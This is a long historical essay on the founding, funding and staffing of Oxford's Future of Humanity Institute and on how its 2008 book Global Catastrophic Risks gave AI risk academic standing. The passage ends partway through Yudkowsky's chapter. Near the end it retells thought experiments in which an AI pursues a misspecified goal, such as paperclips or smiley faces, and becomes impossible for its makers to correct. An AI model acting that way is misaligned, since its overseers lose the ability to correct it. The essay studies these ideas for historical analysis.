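# How the Future of Humanity Institute gave AI risk an academic home at Oxford

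## AI risk before 2005 and what academic standing certifies

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, within the Faculty of Philosophy, and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. In the early years they worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, but the institute later became best known for its work on AI risk, which here means the claim that artificial intelligence far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

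This claim predates FHI. Before 2005 its most persistent advocates wrote on mailing lists and personal websites, and some of them ran a small American charity. After 2005 FHI's members put it into an Oxford University Press book, an academic conference and refereed journals. To judge how much Oxford's name helped, we need to know what the claim looked like beforehand and what a university, journal or press vouches for when it lends its name.

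### The claim around 2000

Parts of the argument were already old. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traced it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

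Bostrom's own early contributions were a definition of superintelligence and forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive. In *FAQ*, a mailing list post, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would run on a digital computer, a network or an augmented human brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with expected hardware progress and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) defended the weaker claim that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within fifty years, and urged philosophers to start thinking about the consequences.

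*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by Bostrom, added the argument that such machines could be dangerous. It defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and it listed "Badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways this could happen suddenly. The makers of the first superintelligence might give it the wrong goals by mistake, for instance by treating a subgoal as a final goal. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the better-known version from 2003, as Ough (2025) retells it in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a machine told to improve a paperclip factory's output ends up converting the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.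 In both stories, a badly stated goal and enough ability to pursue it are sufficient to cause harm without malice on anyone's part.

The argument was still thin. The entry in the 2002 paper is one short paragraph, and it assumes, as Bostrom stated openly, that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to destroy humanity. He gave the scenario no probability, but he did rank the sudden disasters roughly by likelihood. Superintelligence came fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus and behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm assertion. A reader in 2002 who knew nothing about Bostrom would have had a coherent scenario, a few analogies, and little else to go on.

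### The people who made it

Most of those who took the scenario seriously at that time belonged to or were close to the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of the human body and mind. Its main meeting place in the 1990s was the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a Californian group that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. Regulars included Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden and later one of FHI's first researchers, and the economist Robin Hanson, later an FHI research associate. Bostrom also joined in the 1990s. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* he wrote that the quality of postings on such lists was varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best exchanges were well ahead of printed books and journals.

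The list gave people with no common discipline a place to work out an idea that no journal editor was asking for. But it also associated the idea with odd subjects. The same circles discussed space colonisation, uploading minds to computers, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. By Bostrom's own account, the public saw cryonics as a macabre scam. An outsider who came across AI risk there would have come across these subjects too.

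In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom wrote in the 2005 history that it was meant partly to give all transhumanist groups a common organisation, and partly to develop a "more mature and academically respectable" transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The association used academic methods. More than fifty people commented on drafts of a long question-and-answer document setting out the movement's positions, and the association started a scholarly online journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which it later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. All three participants in the 2001 meeting that led to the association's reorganisation, including Bostrom, held teaching or research posts at universities.

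Bostrom's phrase about respectability shows that he had seen, well before Oxford, that the manner and setting of an idea affect who will listen to it. It does not show that he founded FHI to make a belief about machines look respectable, since he was describing the aims of a movement whose main concern was human enhancement, seven years after the event. The same essay contains a small instance of the attention he paid to standing. In its survey of academic work on transhumanist themes, Bostrom names a couple of dozen writers but notes the standing of only one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he calls "an independent scholar".

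Yudkowsky was the claim's other main advocate. He had left school to teach himself, and in July 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's history page, its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem.

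Yudkowsky's writing from those years reached readers without needing an editor's approval. On 18 April 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced on the Extropian list a 740-kilobyte text about how to build a benevolent machine, which had taken eight months to produce. He called it an "open commentary" version and asked readers to check its list of answered questions before sending objections, since he had already heard many of them. The Singularity Institute then published the work itself, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which framed the central question as whether a transhuman mind would be safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile. Critics published in the same way. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted on a web page, Hibbard (2003) objected that the institute's analysis ignored the political process, which he thought essential to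 safe AI. Some of the criticism was serious, but no editor could require an author to answer an objection before publishing.

### Bostrom's way to Oxford

Bostrom moved in these circles and held academic posts at the same time. According to Bostrom, in *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a first degree at Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, then a master's in philosophy and physics at Stockholm, and wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London. From 1996 to 2000 he worked on a philosophy doctorate at the London School of Economics. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick picked the dissertation for a Routledge series of outstanding theses. Two years as a lecturer at Yale followed, and then, from 2003 to 2005, a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty. (Ough, in a magazine article on FHI, has him at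 Oxford by 2001, but the 2002 paper on existential risks still carries his Yale address.)

Hardly any of this depended on AI risk. The work he published in leading philosophy journals before he reached Oxford, including *Mind* and the *Journal of Philosophy*, was about anthropic reasoning, which asks how to draw conclusions from evidence that can be had only if an observer exists. Whoever assessed him for the Oxford fellowship probably gave the most weight to this strong record in a recognised part of philosophy. His papers on machine intelligence were mostly in futures journals and in the transhumanists' own periodical. The fellowship nevertheless allowed him to write about either subject.

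### What each academic form certifies

Academic affiliation, a formal post or unit inside a university, supplies a name, a set of employment rules and access to grants. The appointment behind it is a judgment about a person. Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was interviewed at Oxford in July 2005. Ough reports that in the philosophy faculty's Ryle room he explained some neuroscience to the staff assessing him and showed an aptitude for web design. He got the job. The panel could judge whether he was well trained and could explain himself to people outside his subject, but it was not assessing what he would later write about the end of the world, which would also carry the university's name.

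A refereed journal article comes closer to certifying a claim. Before a journal or press accepts a manuscript, other specialists can judge whether the question is worth asking, whether the argument holds together and whether the author knows the literature. An editor can refuse the paper until the author has answered their objections. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the philosophy faculty's "currency" was much-cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals. But referees can rarely test a forecast, and there are no data to check on a machine that nobody has built. It is also unclear who counts as a specialist. Bostrom remarked in the 2002 paper how little systematic work on existential risks there was, so its referees must have come from neighbouring fields or already shared his interest.

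Oxford's online archive marks *Existential risks* (Bostrom, 2002) as "Peer reviewed". The paper appeared in a journal started by the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded. There is no reason to doubt that someone refereed it. But the archive would give an article in *Mind* the same label, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether a journal uses referees with no ties to the author's cause or is run by his allies.

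A university press checks the chapters of an edited volume indirectly. It normally sends the proposal or manuscript to outside readers, who advise on the book as a whole, while the volume's editors choose the contributors and read each chapter closely. The published chapters all carry the press's name. A contributor's inclusion depends largely on the editors' trust, so it matters who the editors are and what they already believe.

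A technical report is a paper that an institute issues itself, usually in a numbered series, without outside assessment. FHI issued many. "Racing to the Precipice", a model of competition between AI developers by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, came out as FHI's Technical Report 2013-1, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. The *Curriculum Vitae* lists the report among the contributed chapters and articles and the published version among the journal papers. Only the journal version had the approval of an editor who did not work at FHI. Until then, the report had received no outside scrutiny, like Yudkowsky's self-published book. It differed from the book in the name on its cover and because a university panel had at some point approved at least some of its authors.

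### Credibility and correctness

Credibility here means readers' willingness to take a claim seriously before they have checked it, which is separate from whether the claim is correct. The journal's version of the 2002 paper gives Bostrom's address as Yale, while the copy on his own website has "Oxford University" under the title. This difference has no bearing on how likely the paper's scenario of a badly programmed machine is.

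An academic affiliation is still evidence that an author is trained and argues carefully, and readers who can't check everything have reason to prefer an author whom competent people have examined and hired. Affiliation is much weaker evidence for predictions the examiners could not assess. A philosophy panel has no special knowledge of when machines will overtake people or what they will then do.

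An idea's lack of credibility does not show that it is wrong, either. Eric Drexler, an engineer who would later work at FHI, argued in 1986 that molecular machines could build almost anything atom by atom. Mainstream nanotechnologists distanced themselves from him, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, held that such machines were impossible. Bostrom maintained in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. Bostrom was not a neutral judge, but whether or not Drexler was right, a field can shun an idea to protect its reputation without having refuted it.

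For a new subject, the more immediate problem is money. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. This is an in-house report (Report 2024-1), and Sandberg says it will be neither unbiased nor complete, but on this point it agrees with Bostrom, who in 2002 attributed the neglect of existential risks partly to the "unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative nature of the subject". A new subject needs money to build the track record that funders want to see first, and one that falls between departments has no colleagues to argue for it in the meantime.

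A private donor can ignore these preferences, and FHI started because James Martin, an entrepreneur who was planning to fund future-minded research at Oxford, did so. Bostrom's fellowship helped him more here than any of his papers on AI. According to Ough, membership of the philosophy faculty gave him his opening. He learned of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and took his case to the university's development office.

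## How the institute was founded inside Oxford

Savulescu's tip led Bostrom to Oxford's development office, which looks for donors and tries to match them with academics whose work they might fund. Bostrom's subject was close to James Martin's interests. Martin had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made a fortune lecturing, writing and consulting on information technology. In his late-1970s book *The Wired Society*, he anticipated personal computers and the internet when hardly anyone could imagine them.

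Bostrom had already come across Martin, and the two soon had formal ties. Martin founded the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization in 2004, according to the nonprofit Lifeboat Foundation (2007). Bostrom's *CV* lists a fellowship there from 2005 to 2006, which overlaps with FHI's first months. In 2006 Martin also produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared.

FHI's staff used to tell a more dramatic story about how the two men came to an agreement, which Ough passes on as lore. In the version he heard, the university liked to seat donors next to exciting academics at dinner, and Martin was "blown away" when Bostrom talked to him about existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and that he no longer remembers which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013, so nobody can now confirm the story. The tip, the fellowship and Martin's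 existing worry about the coming century are enough to explain the outcome without it.

### Martin's gift and the School

Oxford received the money in June 2005, and published figures for it vary. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, a news item in *Physics Today*, gives £60 million, or $100 million. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* also gives £60 million. Ough gives more than £70 million, and Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* gives $100 million, or £66 million. Oxford's own figure, in the Oxford Martin School's *Honorary degree recognises James Martin's vision* (2009), is $100 million. This is the safest figure to use because it agrees with reports from 2005. The sterling amounts probably differ because writers converted it at the exchange rates of different years.

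In 2009, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School*, Martin offered to match up to $50 million of other people's donations, and thirty donors took up the offer. This raised a second $100 million, which had nothing to do with FHI's founding.

The School later called the 2005 gift the largest in the university's history. The Independent, writing at the time, more cautiously called it one of the biggest that any British university had received. Oxford invested the money to produce about £3 million a year, indefinitely, for a new James Martin 21st Century School. According to *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, a small central staff and about ten fellows would form a hub, with research institutes on particular subjects as its spokes. Each institute would get three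 years of funding based on a project outline with clearly defined objectives, except Martin's earlier institute, which was to tie the others together.

FHI began with a grant that was enough for a few people for three years, and Sandberg still called FHI a "three-year project" when he wrote its final report in 2024. FHI was an unusual choice compared with the School's other plans. The three early institutes that CORDIS names worked on the mind, ageing and environmental change. The School's published list of dangers included climate change, food shortages, influenza, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. AI was not on the list, although "rapid technological change" could include it. But Martin spoke of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", and he thought university researchers had become too specialised. He was therefore probably easier to interest than most donors in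 a group that had no home discipline and wanted to study how humanity might end.

The three-year outline is the only formal test FHI as a whole is known to have passed at the start. Nothing in the accounts of the founding suggests that anyone at Oxford considered whether superintelligent machines were likely or dangerous.

### What Oxford supplied

An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy that the School was "a virtual school in a way", with no central physical base, so its institutes had to be housed elsewhere in the university. FHI therefore had two hosts. The School paid for it, and the Faculty of Philosophy appointed and employed its staff.

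FHI also had close ties to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which dated from 2003. According to Sandberg, FHI for a long time grew up "inside and alongside" the centre, and the two shared offices in Littlegate House, a maze-like building near Pembroke College full of small university units. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who then worked at the Uehiro Centre, helped to set up the institute, and a page of her notebook listing possible names for it survives. The centre gave FHI an intellectual justification as well as office space. Its purpose was to encourage careful public reasoning about ethical problems, and Sandberg argues that questions about global policy and future generations belong to practical ethics as much as questions at a hospital bedside do.

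Within the School, FHI's task was to look for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes dealt with narrower ones. The School also spanned Oxford's faculties and colleges, which made it easier to meet people in other fields. Under its director, Ian Goldin, the School asked how each project's research could change anything in the world, and it helped pay for policy work abroad when there was a good answer. This focus on practical effects suited FHI better than the philosophy faculty's interest in publishing in prestigious journals.

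Martin kept helping FHI after funding it. Sandberg writes that he spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its work. In the School's obituary, Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013), Goldin describes him as "intimately involved" with the School's programmes. Someone who had met him a couple of times wrote in a tribute on the forum LessWrong, *James Martin's death* (2013), "Without him, there would have been no FHI." Tributes tend to be generous, but the School did extend FHI's three-year grant until 2012. It is now impossible to tell how much of that extension FHI owed to Martin's favour and how much to its own output.

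Outsiders already linked Martin closely with the institute. In 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation gave him its award in recognition of what it called "his" Future of Humanity Institute and the institute's study of global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very great harm worldwide. His money had begun to pay for that work only about two years earlier. The foundation had concerns similar to FHI's, so it was not a typical observer.

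### The first staff

Oxford moved quickly, interviewing Sandberg in July 2005, a month after the gift, and he started in January 2006. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki page that Issa Rice began, lists the next researchers to join. Rebecca Roache came in 2006 to work on ethical questions about human enhancement and new technology. In December of that year, Rafaela Hillerbrand joined to study decisions under risk and uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel joined as a research fellow in theoretical ethics. Including Sandberg, this makes four, but Sandberg and Ough both count three salaried researchers besides the director. The two counts may refer to different moments, or someone's salary may have come from another source.

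FHI appointed none of the four to work on AI. Sandberg and Bostrom both cared about it, but the institute did not make its first appointments in technical AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, until 2011 and 2012.

Bostrom told Ough that he wanted "brainpower especially", and people willing to work where no clear method yet existed. But appointment panels included faculty members from outside the institute, and Sandberg writes that some hires had to be people whose work these outsiders, and academics generally, could understand. A philosopher of decision under uncertainty would pass this test easily, but someone who had published only mailing-list essays about superintelligence would not. Looking back, Sandberg complains that the rules made it impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background. This screening made FHI's researchers credible to strangers, but it would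 have kept out Yudkowsky, who had thought about AI risk for longer than most of them.

Oxford's employment rules made dismissing people "basically impossible", as Sandberg puts it, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years. This let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates, because he could let a contract lapse if things didn't work out. Perhaps 30 per cent of the people FHI hired over its lifetime got an extension. Sandberg thinks the short contracts selected for people who loved the work over those who wanted a career, but a short contract also gives a researcher a strong reason to publish things that the next employer will recognise.

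### ENHANCE and the pressure to be legible

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with money from the European Union. According to its CORDIS record, the project responded to a topic in the Commission's 2004 work programme on science and society, the ethics of research "to enhance human mental and physical capacities". A consortium coordinated from Bristol proposed to study four areas: cognition, mood, physical performance in sport, and life extension. The partners promised to document the science, evaluate it ethically, help policymakers and inform the public by reviewing the literature, holding workshops and a conference, and publishing academic papers, popular articles and a website.

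Oxford's part, which FHI shared with the Uehiro Centre, was cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or other means to make people think better. A March 2006 blog post, *EU ENHANCE project*, already describes the ethics of cognitive enhancement as FHI's special assignment. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Sandberg built the project's website that month and helped to organise workshops in May 2006 and March 2007. Sandberg writes that the staff tried to produce such "deliverables", the outputs a funder can check, while protecting space for the questions that really interested them.

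Being part of Oxford made it easier to join such a consortium. A university centre can do so routinely, with a finance office to handle the money and a neighbouring ethics centre to share its experience. A new group of four or five people with no track record would have had a much harder time on its own. The subject also helped, because bioethicists already debated enhancement and reviewers could tell good work on it from bad. It is hard to imagine the same work programme including a line about a badly programmed superintelligence.

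Enhancement was also a topic FHI could discuss with its neighbours. In October 2006 it held a joint workshop with the School's programme on the ethics of the new biosciences. In November that programme's newsletter, the James Martin 21st Century School's *BEP Newsletter* (2006), announced joint conferences with the School's institutes for infectious diseases and environmental change. Researchers in medicine or ecology could see the use of an ethicist of biotechnology.

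The pressure to do such work went beyond ENHANCE. Sandberg writes that in the early years FHI's members felt "strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", meaning papers that scholars outside the subject could recognise and assess. They did some research on less relevant topics to bring in money and fit in at Oxford. FHI's output included forty journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and some readers worried that it lacked focus. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong reply, written from the institute's point of view, that blames a lack of unrestricted money. It says staff had to "chase academic funding pots", which forced them into work that mattered less to them. The writer was also appealing to private donors and feared they might hold the scattered work against FHI, which was a reason to stress that FHI had not chosen it.

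The enhancement research was a real interest of Bostrom's, not a front for the study of catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute's first placeholder web page, from 2005, lists four research programmes. The first is on global catastrophic risks. The next two are about human enhancement, one on how to increase human potential and one on how people judge attempts to do so. The last covers future technologies, and it mentions artificial intelligence once, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology that might influence the human future. On the page, the institute promises a background that is "missing from contemporary bioethical and biopolitical discussions". Bostrom drew up this agenda before ENHANCE began, and he had worked on enhancement since his time with the World Transhumanist Association, so the EU grant paid for something he already wanted to study.

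At FHI's welcome event, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom described three streams of work: enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about very large questions. Catastrophic risk was on the agenda from the first day, but money and staff time went mostly to enhancement at first, and for several years catastrophic risk had less money of its own. An article by Bostrom and Sandberg on cognitive enhancement, published in 2009, was FHI's most cited by 2011. By about 2010, Sandberg writes, the staff had decided that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risk and AI, and most of them moved on while he continued some of the enhancement work.

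### Who paid until 2016

In the final report Sandberg sets out FHI's main sources of money up to 2016.

| Source | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin 21st Century School: first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Founding and running the institute |
| The same School, by then the Oxford Martin School: Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
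| One private donor, as a supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | As above |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance modelling |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |

The first grant was modest. It averaged roughly £200,000 a year from 2006 to 2012, about a fifteenth of the School's annual income from Martin's endowment, and supported a director and three researchers. According to Sandberg, 60 per cent of the funding over the whole period came from the School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. He does not say whether the £760,000 includes the supplementary £225,000, but the shares hold either way. The total is about £4.2 million if it does and £4.4 million if it does not.

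Sandberg's breakdown omits ENHANCE, which he names as the first major project, and two large research grants that FHI's researchers won in 2015. His percentages therefore can't cover all of the institute's income, and they don't show how much of the early budget the EU supplied. Martin's School was the largest of the sources he counts, and he remembers outside grants as a necessity.

After the enhancement years, FHI still had to take on work for its funding, including a project paid for by the insurer Amlin. Insurers relied on the same few catastrophe models, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could make them all fail together. FHI's researchers studied the biases and social pressures behind this reliance, and in 2015 they produced a scoring system for the risk. Sandberg found the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford collaboration. Private donations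 were few, and the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records about ten for 2008 to 2010.

The Oxford Martin School gives two dates for the end of its support. Its *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, while its 2018 news item *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* says funding continued until 2015. Sandberg's figures explain most of the difference. Direct funding ended when the founding grant and its extensions ran out in 2012. From then until 2014, the School paid through a separate programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed and in which FHI's researchers worked.

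People at Oxford did not always distinguish between the two. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, dates both bodies to 2005, although the programme began in 2011. The gap between 2014 and 2015 remains unexplained. It may reflect money that FHI spent after the programme formally ended, or an imprecise date in a press notice. The safest conclusion is that direct funding ended in 2012 and indirect funding in 2014 or 2015.

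### A plainer description of itself

Over these years FHI also changed how it described itself on its website. Sandberg has collected the successive versions. In October 2005 the institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It would study how technology may "change human beings and transform the human condition". By October 2007 its mission was to "pursue big picture questions for humanity", and it said technology might "affect the human condition in fundamental ways". A year later its mission was "to bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity".

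The 2005 version describes FHI as important to the whole species, and its language about changing human beings would have sounded familiar on the Extropian list. The 2007 version no longer calls FHI humanity's best effort or mentions technology changing human beings. The 2008 sentence leaves out technology and commits FHI to scholarship, in terms that a sceptical colleague in philosophy could have read without objecting.

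The soberest version of FHI's mission was on its website in October 2008, a month after *Global Catastrophic Risks* came out with Oxford University Press. Its wording fits Sandberg's memory of a small group that felt it had to make sense to other academics, but it is weak evidence for that pressure. He calls the wording "blander" without giving a reason, and institutions often tone down their first slogans. The modest wording didn't last. In 2010 "careful thinking" replaced the reference to excellent scholarship, and by October 2011 FHI was describing itself as "the leading research centre" in its area. Bostrom's stated way of choosing topics was also less conventional than the 2008 sentence suggests. In FHI's first progress report, from April 2006, he called its agenda "opportunistic", meaning that it would take up questions that were open to analysis and where new insights would do most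 to help humanity steer its future.

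## The 2008 book Global Catastrophic Risks

Global catastrophic risks headed the list of research programmes on FHI's first web page, and in 2008 Oxford University Press published an edited book with that title. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) write that they conceived it in 2004, while Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, was visiting Oxford. That was before James Martin made his gift and before FHI existed. FHI later gave Bostrom somewhere to work on the book, and Rafaela Hillerbrand helped the editors with the science. Bostrom thanked Martin for his "visionary support".

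Oxford University Press is a department of the university, so the book carried Oxford's name on its title page as well as in Bostrom's affiliation. The press had already published a book on the subject, *Catastrophe* by the American judge Richard Posner, in 2004. The Future of Humanity Institute's web page for the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives 3 July 2008 as the publication date, although other accounts date it to September.

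### The contents and the contributors

The volume has 22 chapters by 25 authors and 554 pages, excluding front matter. The cosmologist Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, wrote the foreword. The editors put general and methodological chapters first and then sorted the risks by cause. They called this division convenient and often "fairly arbitrary".

| Part | Subjects and authors |
|---|---|
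| Background | Introduction (Bostrom and Ćirković, placed before this part); the far future of the universe (Fred Adams); human evolution (Christopher Wills); beliefs about the end of the world (James Hughes); cognitive biases (Eliezer Yudkowsky); observation selection effects (Ćirković); systems-based risk analysis (Yacov Haimes); insurance (Peter Taylor); public policy (Posner) |
| Risks from nature | Supervolcanoes (Michael Rampino); comets and asteroids (William Napier); radiation from space (Arnon Dar) |
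| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change (David Frame and Myles Allen); pandemics (Edwin Kilbourne); artificial intelligence (Yudkowsky); particle accelerators (Frank Wilczek); social collapse (Robin Hanson) |
| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war (Joseph Cirincione); nuclear terrorism (Gary Ackerman and William Potter); biotechnology (Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba); nanotechnology (Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder); totalitarianism (Bryan Caplan) |

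The AI chapter sits between one on plagues and one by Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. Haimes was a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis. Yudkowsky, from the Singularity Institute, had no university post, but he wrote more of the book than anyone else, with two chapters totaling 67 pages. His 38-page chapter on AI is longer than any other chapter on a single risk except the one on nuclear terrorism, while the chapter on climate change is 22 pages.

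Rees devoted most of his foreword to nuclear weapons, climate change, the loss of species and the misuse of biology. He turned to AI near the end, writing that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people ever need to make. He asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem close to science fiction. This was a modest endorsement, but few people of his standing had said as much about AI in print before 2008.

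### Grouping risks by severity

The editors defined a global catastrophic risk loosely, as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Under their definition, a disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not count, while one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would. They left the range in between vague and thought a precise cut-off unnecessary. Global catastrophes have happened many times by this standard, and the editors' examples include the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars.

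The editors also sorted risks by scope (how many people a disaster would affect) and intensity (how badly it would affect them). Global catastrophic risks are at least worldwide in scope and at least serious in intensity. Existential risks are the worst of these, because they would also cut off future generations. Probability was a third variable, but the editors left it off their diagram.

Selecting subjects by how much harm they could do matters most for a risk with no track record. Insurers can price floods because floods have happened often enough to count, but there are no past disasters caused by superintelligent machines. A book that selected its subjects by measured frequency would therefore have had no place for Yudkowsky's chapter. Selecting by potential harm allows a book to include it and leave the question of likelihood to him.

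The editors knew that severity alone was a weak reason to put asteroids and tyranny in one book, and they joked about a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They gave three better reasons. Some of the risks share a mechanism. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot or dust into the atmosphere and cool the climate. Many of the risks also raise the same problems of method and judgment. Finally, people with limited money and attention have to compare dangers before they can decide which to tackle.

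The mechanisms that the other risks share do little to link them to AI. Hanson's chapter describes another link between risks, which is that a modest disaster can grow if it sets off social collapse. The editors pointed out that his argument does not apply to superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagined it, which would leave people either safe or doomed, with little in between. AI does have one connection to the other risks, since a friendly superintelligence could help to remove them. Otherwise, its place in the book depends on the size of the possible harm, the problems of judgment common to all the risks, and the need to compare them.

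### Yudkowsky's case about AI

Yudkowsky's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He blames much of this on anthropomorphism, the habit of picturing other minds as human. People evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are nearly identical but fails for anything built differently.

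Yudkowsky's evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said they believed that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. A separate group heard the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's role, and they made the same mistake somewhat less often. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's point that people's stated beliefs about a machine may not govern how they imagine it, but it isn't evidence of how real machines will behave.

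Yudkowsky argued that the term "artificial intelligence" covers a far wider range of possible minds than the human species does, so no one should ask what "AIs" in general will want. He gave the name Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake to the error of concluding that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them, without asking whether it would want to. Arguments that AI will kill everyone because it could, or cure diseases because it could, contain the same error. He compared the right approach to civil engineering, where an engineer cannot say whether an arbitrary structure will hold a 30-ton lorry but can design a particular bridge that will.

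Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a machine whose goals would reliably benefit people, and distinguished two ways of failing to build one. In a philosophical failure, the designers choose a goal that sounds good but is misguided, and the machine achieves it. In a technical failure, they choose a good goal, but the machine pursues something else.

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on another 100, and it classified all of them correctly. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said in a footnote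 that the story might be apocryphal, as he could find no first-hand report, but that people who build neural networks do have to guard against this kind of failure.

Yudkowsky then applied the lesson of the tank story to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines. Hibbard had proposed superintelligent machines that learn to recognise human happiness and act to increase it. Yudkowsky argued that a system trained on pictures of smiling faces might treat a tiny drawn smiley as equally good. While the system was weak, it could get smiles only by helping people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys, and its makers could no longer correct it. The danger comes from the change in circumstances between testing and use. Hibbard read a draft and replied that the tank story does not carry over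 to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In his design, human agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky recorded this objection in another footnote and referred readers to his own answer elsewhere.

The argument about speed starts from Good's intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement. To show how a slow process can turn into a fast one, he described Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of further splittings that each one causes, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's team steadily added layers of uranium and graphite until *k* could pass 1. With the control rods out far enough, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

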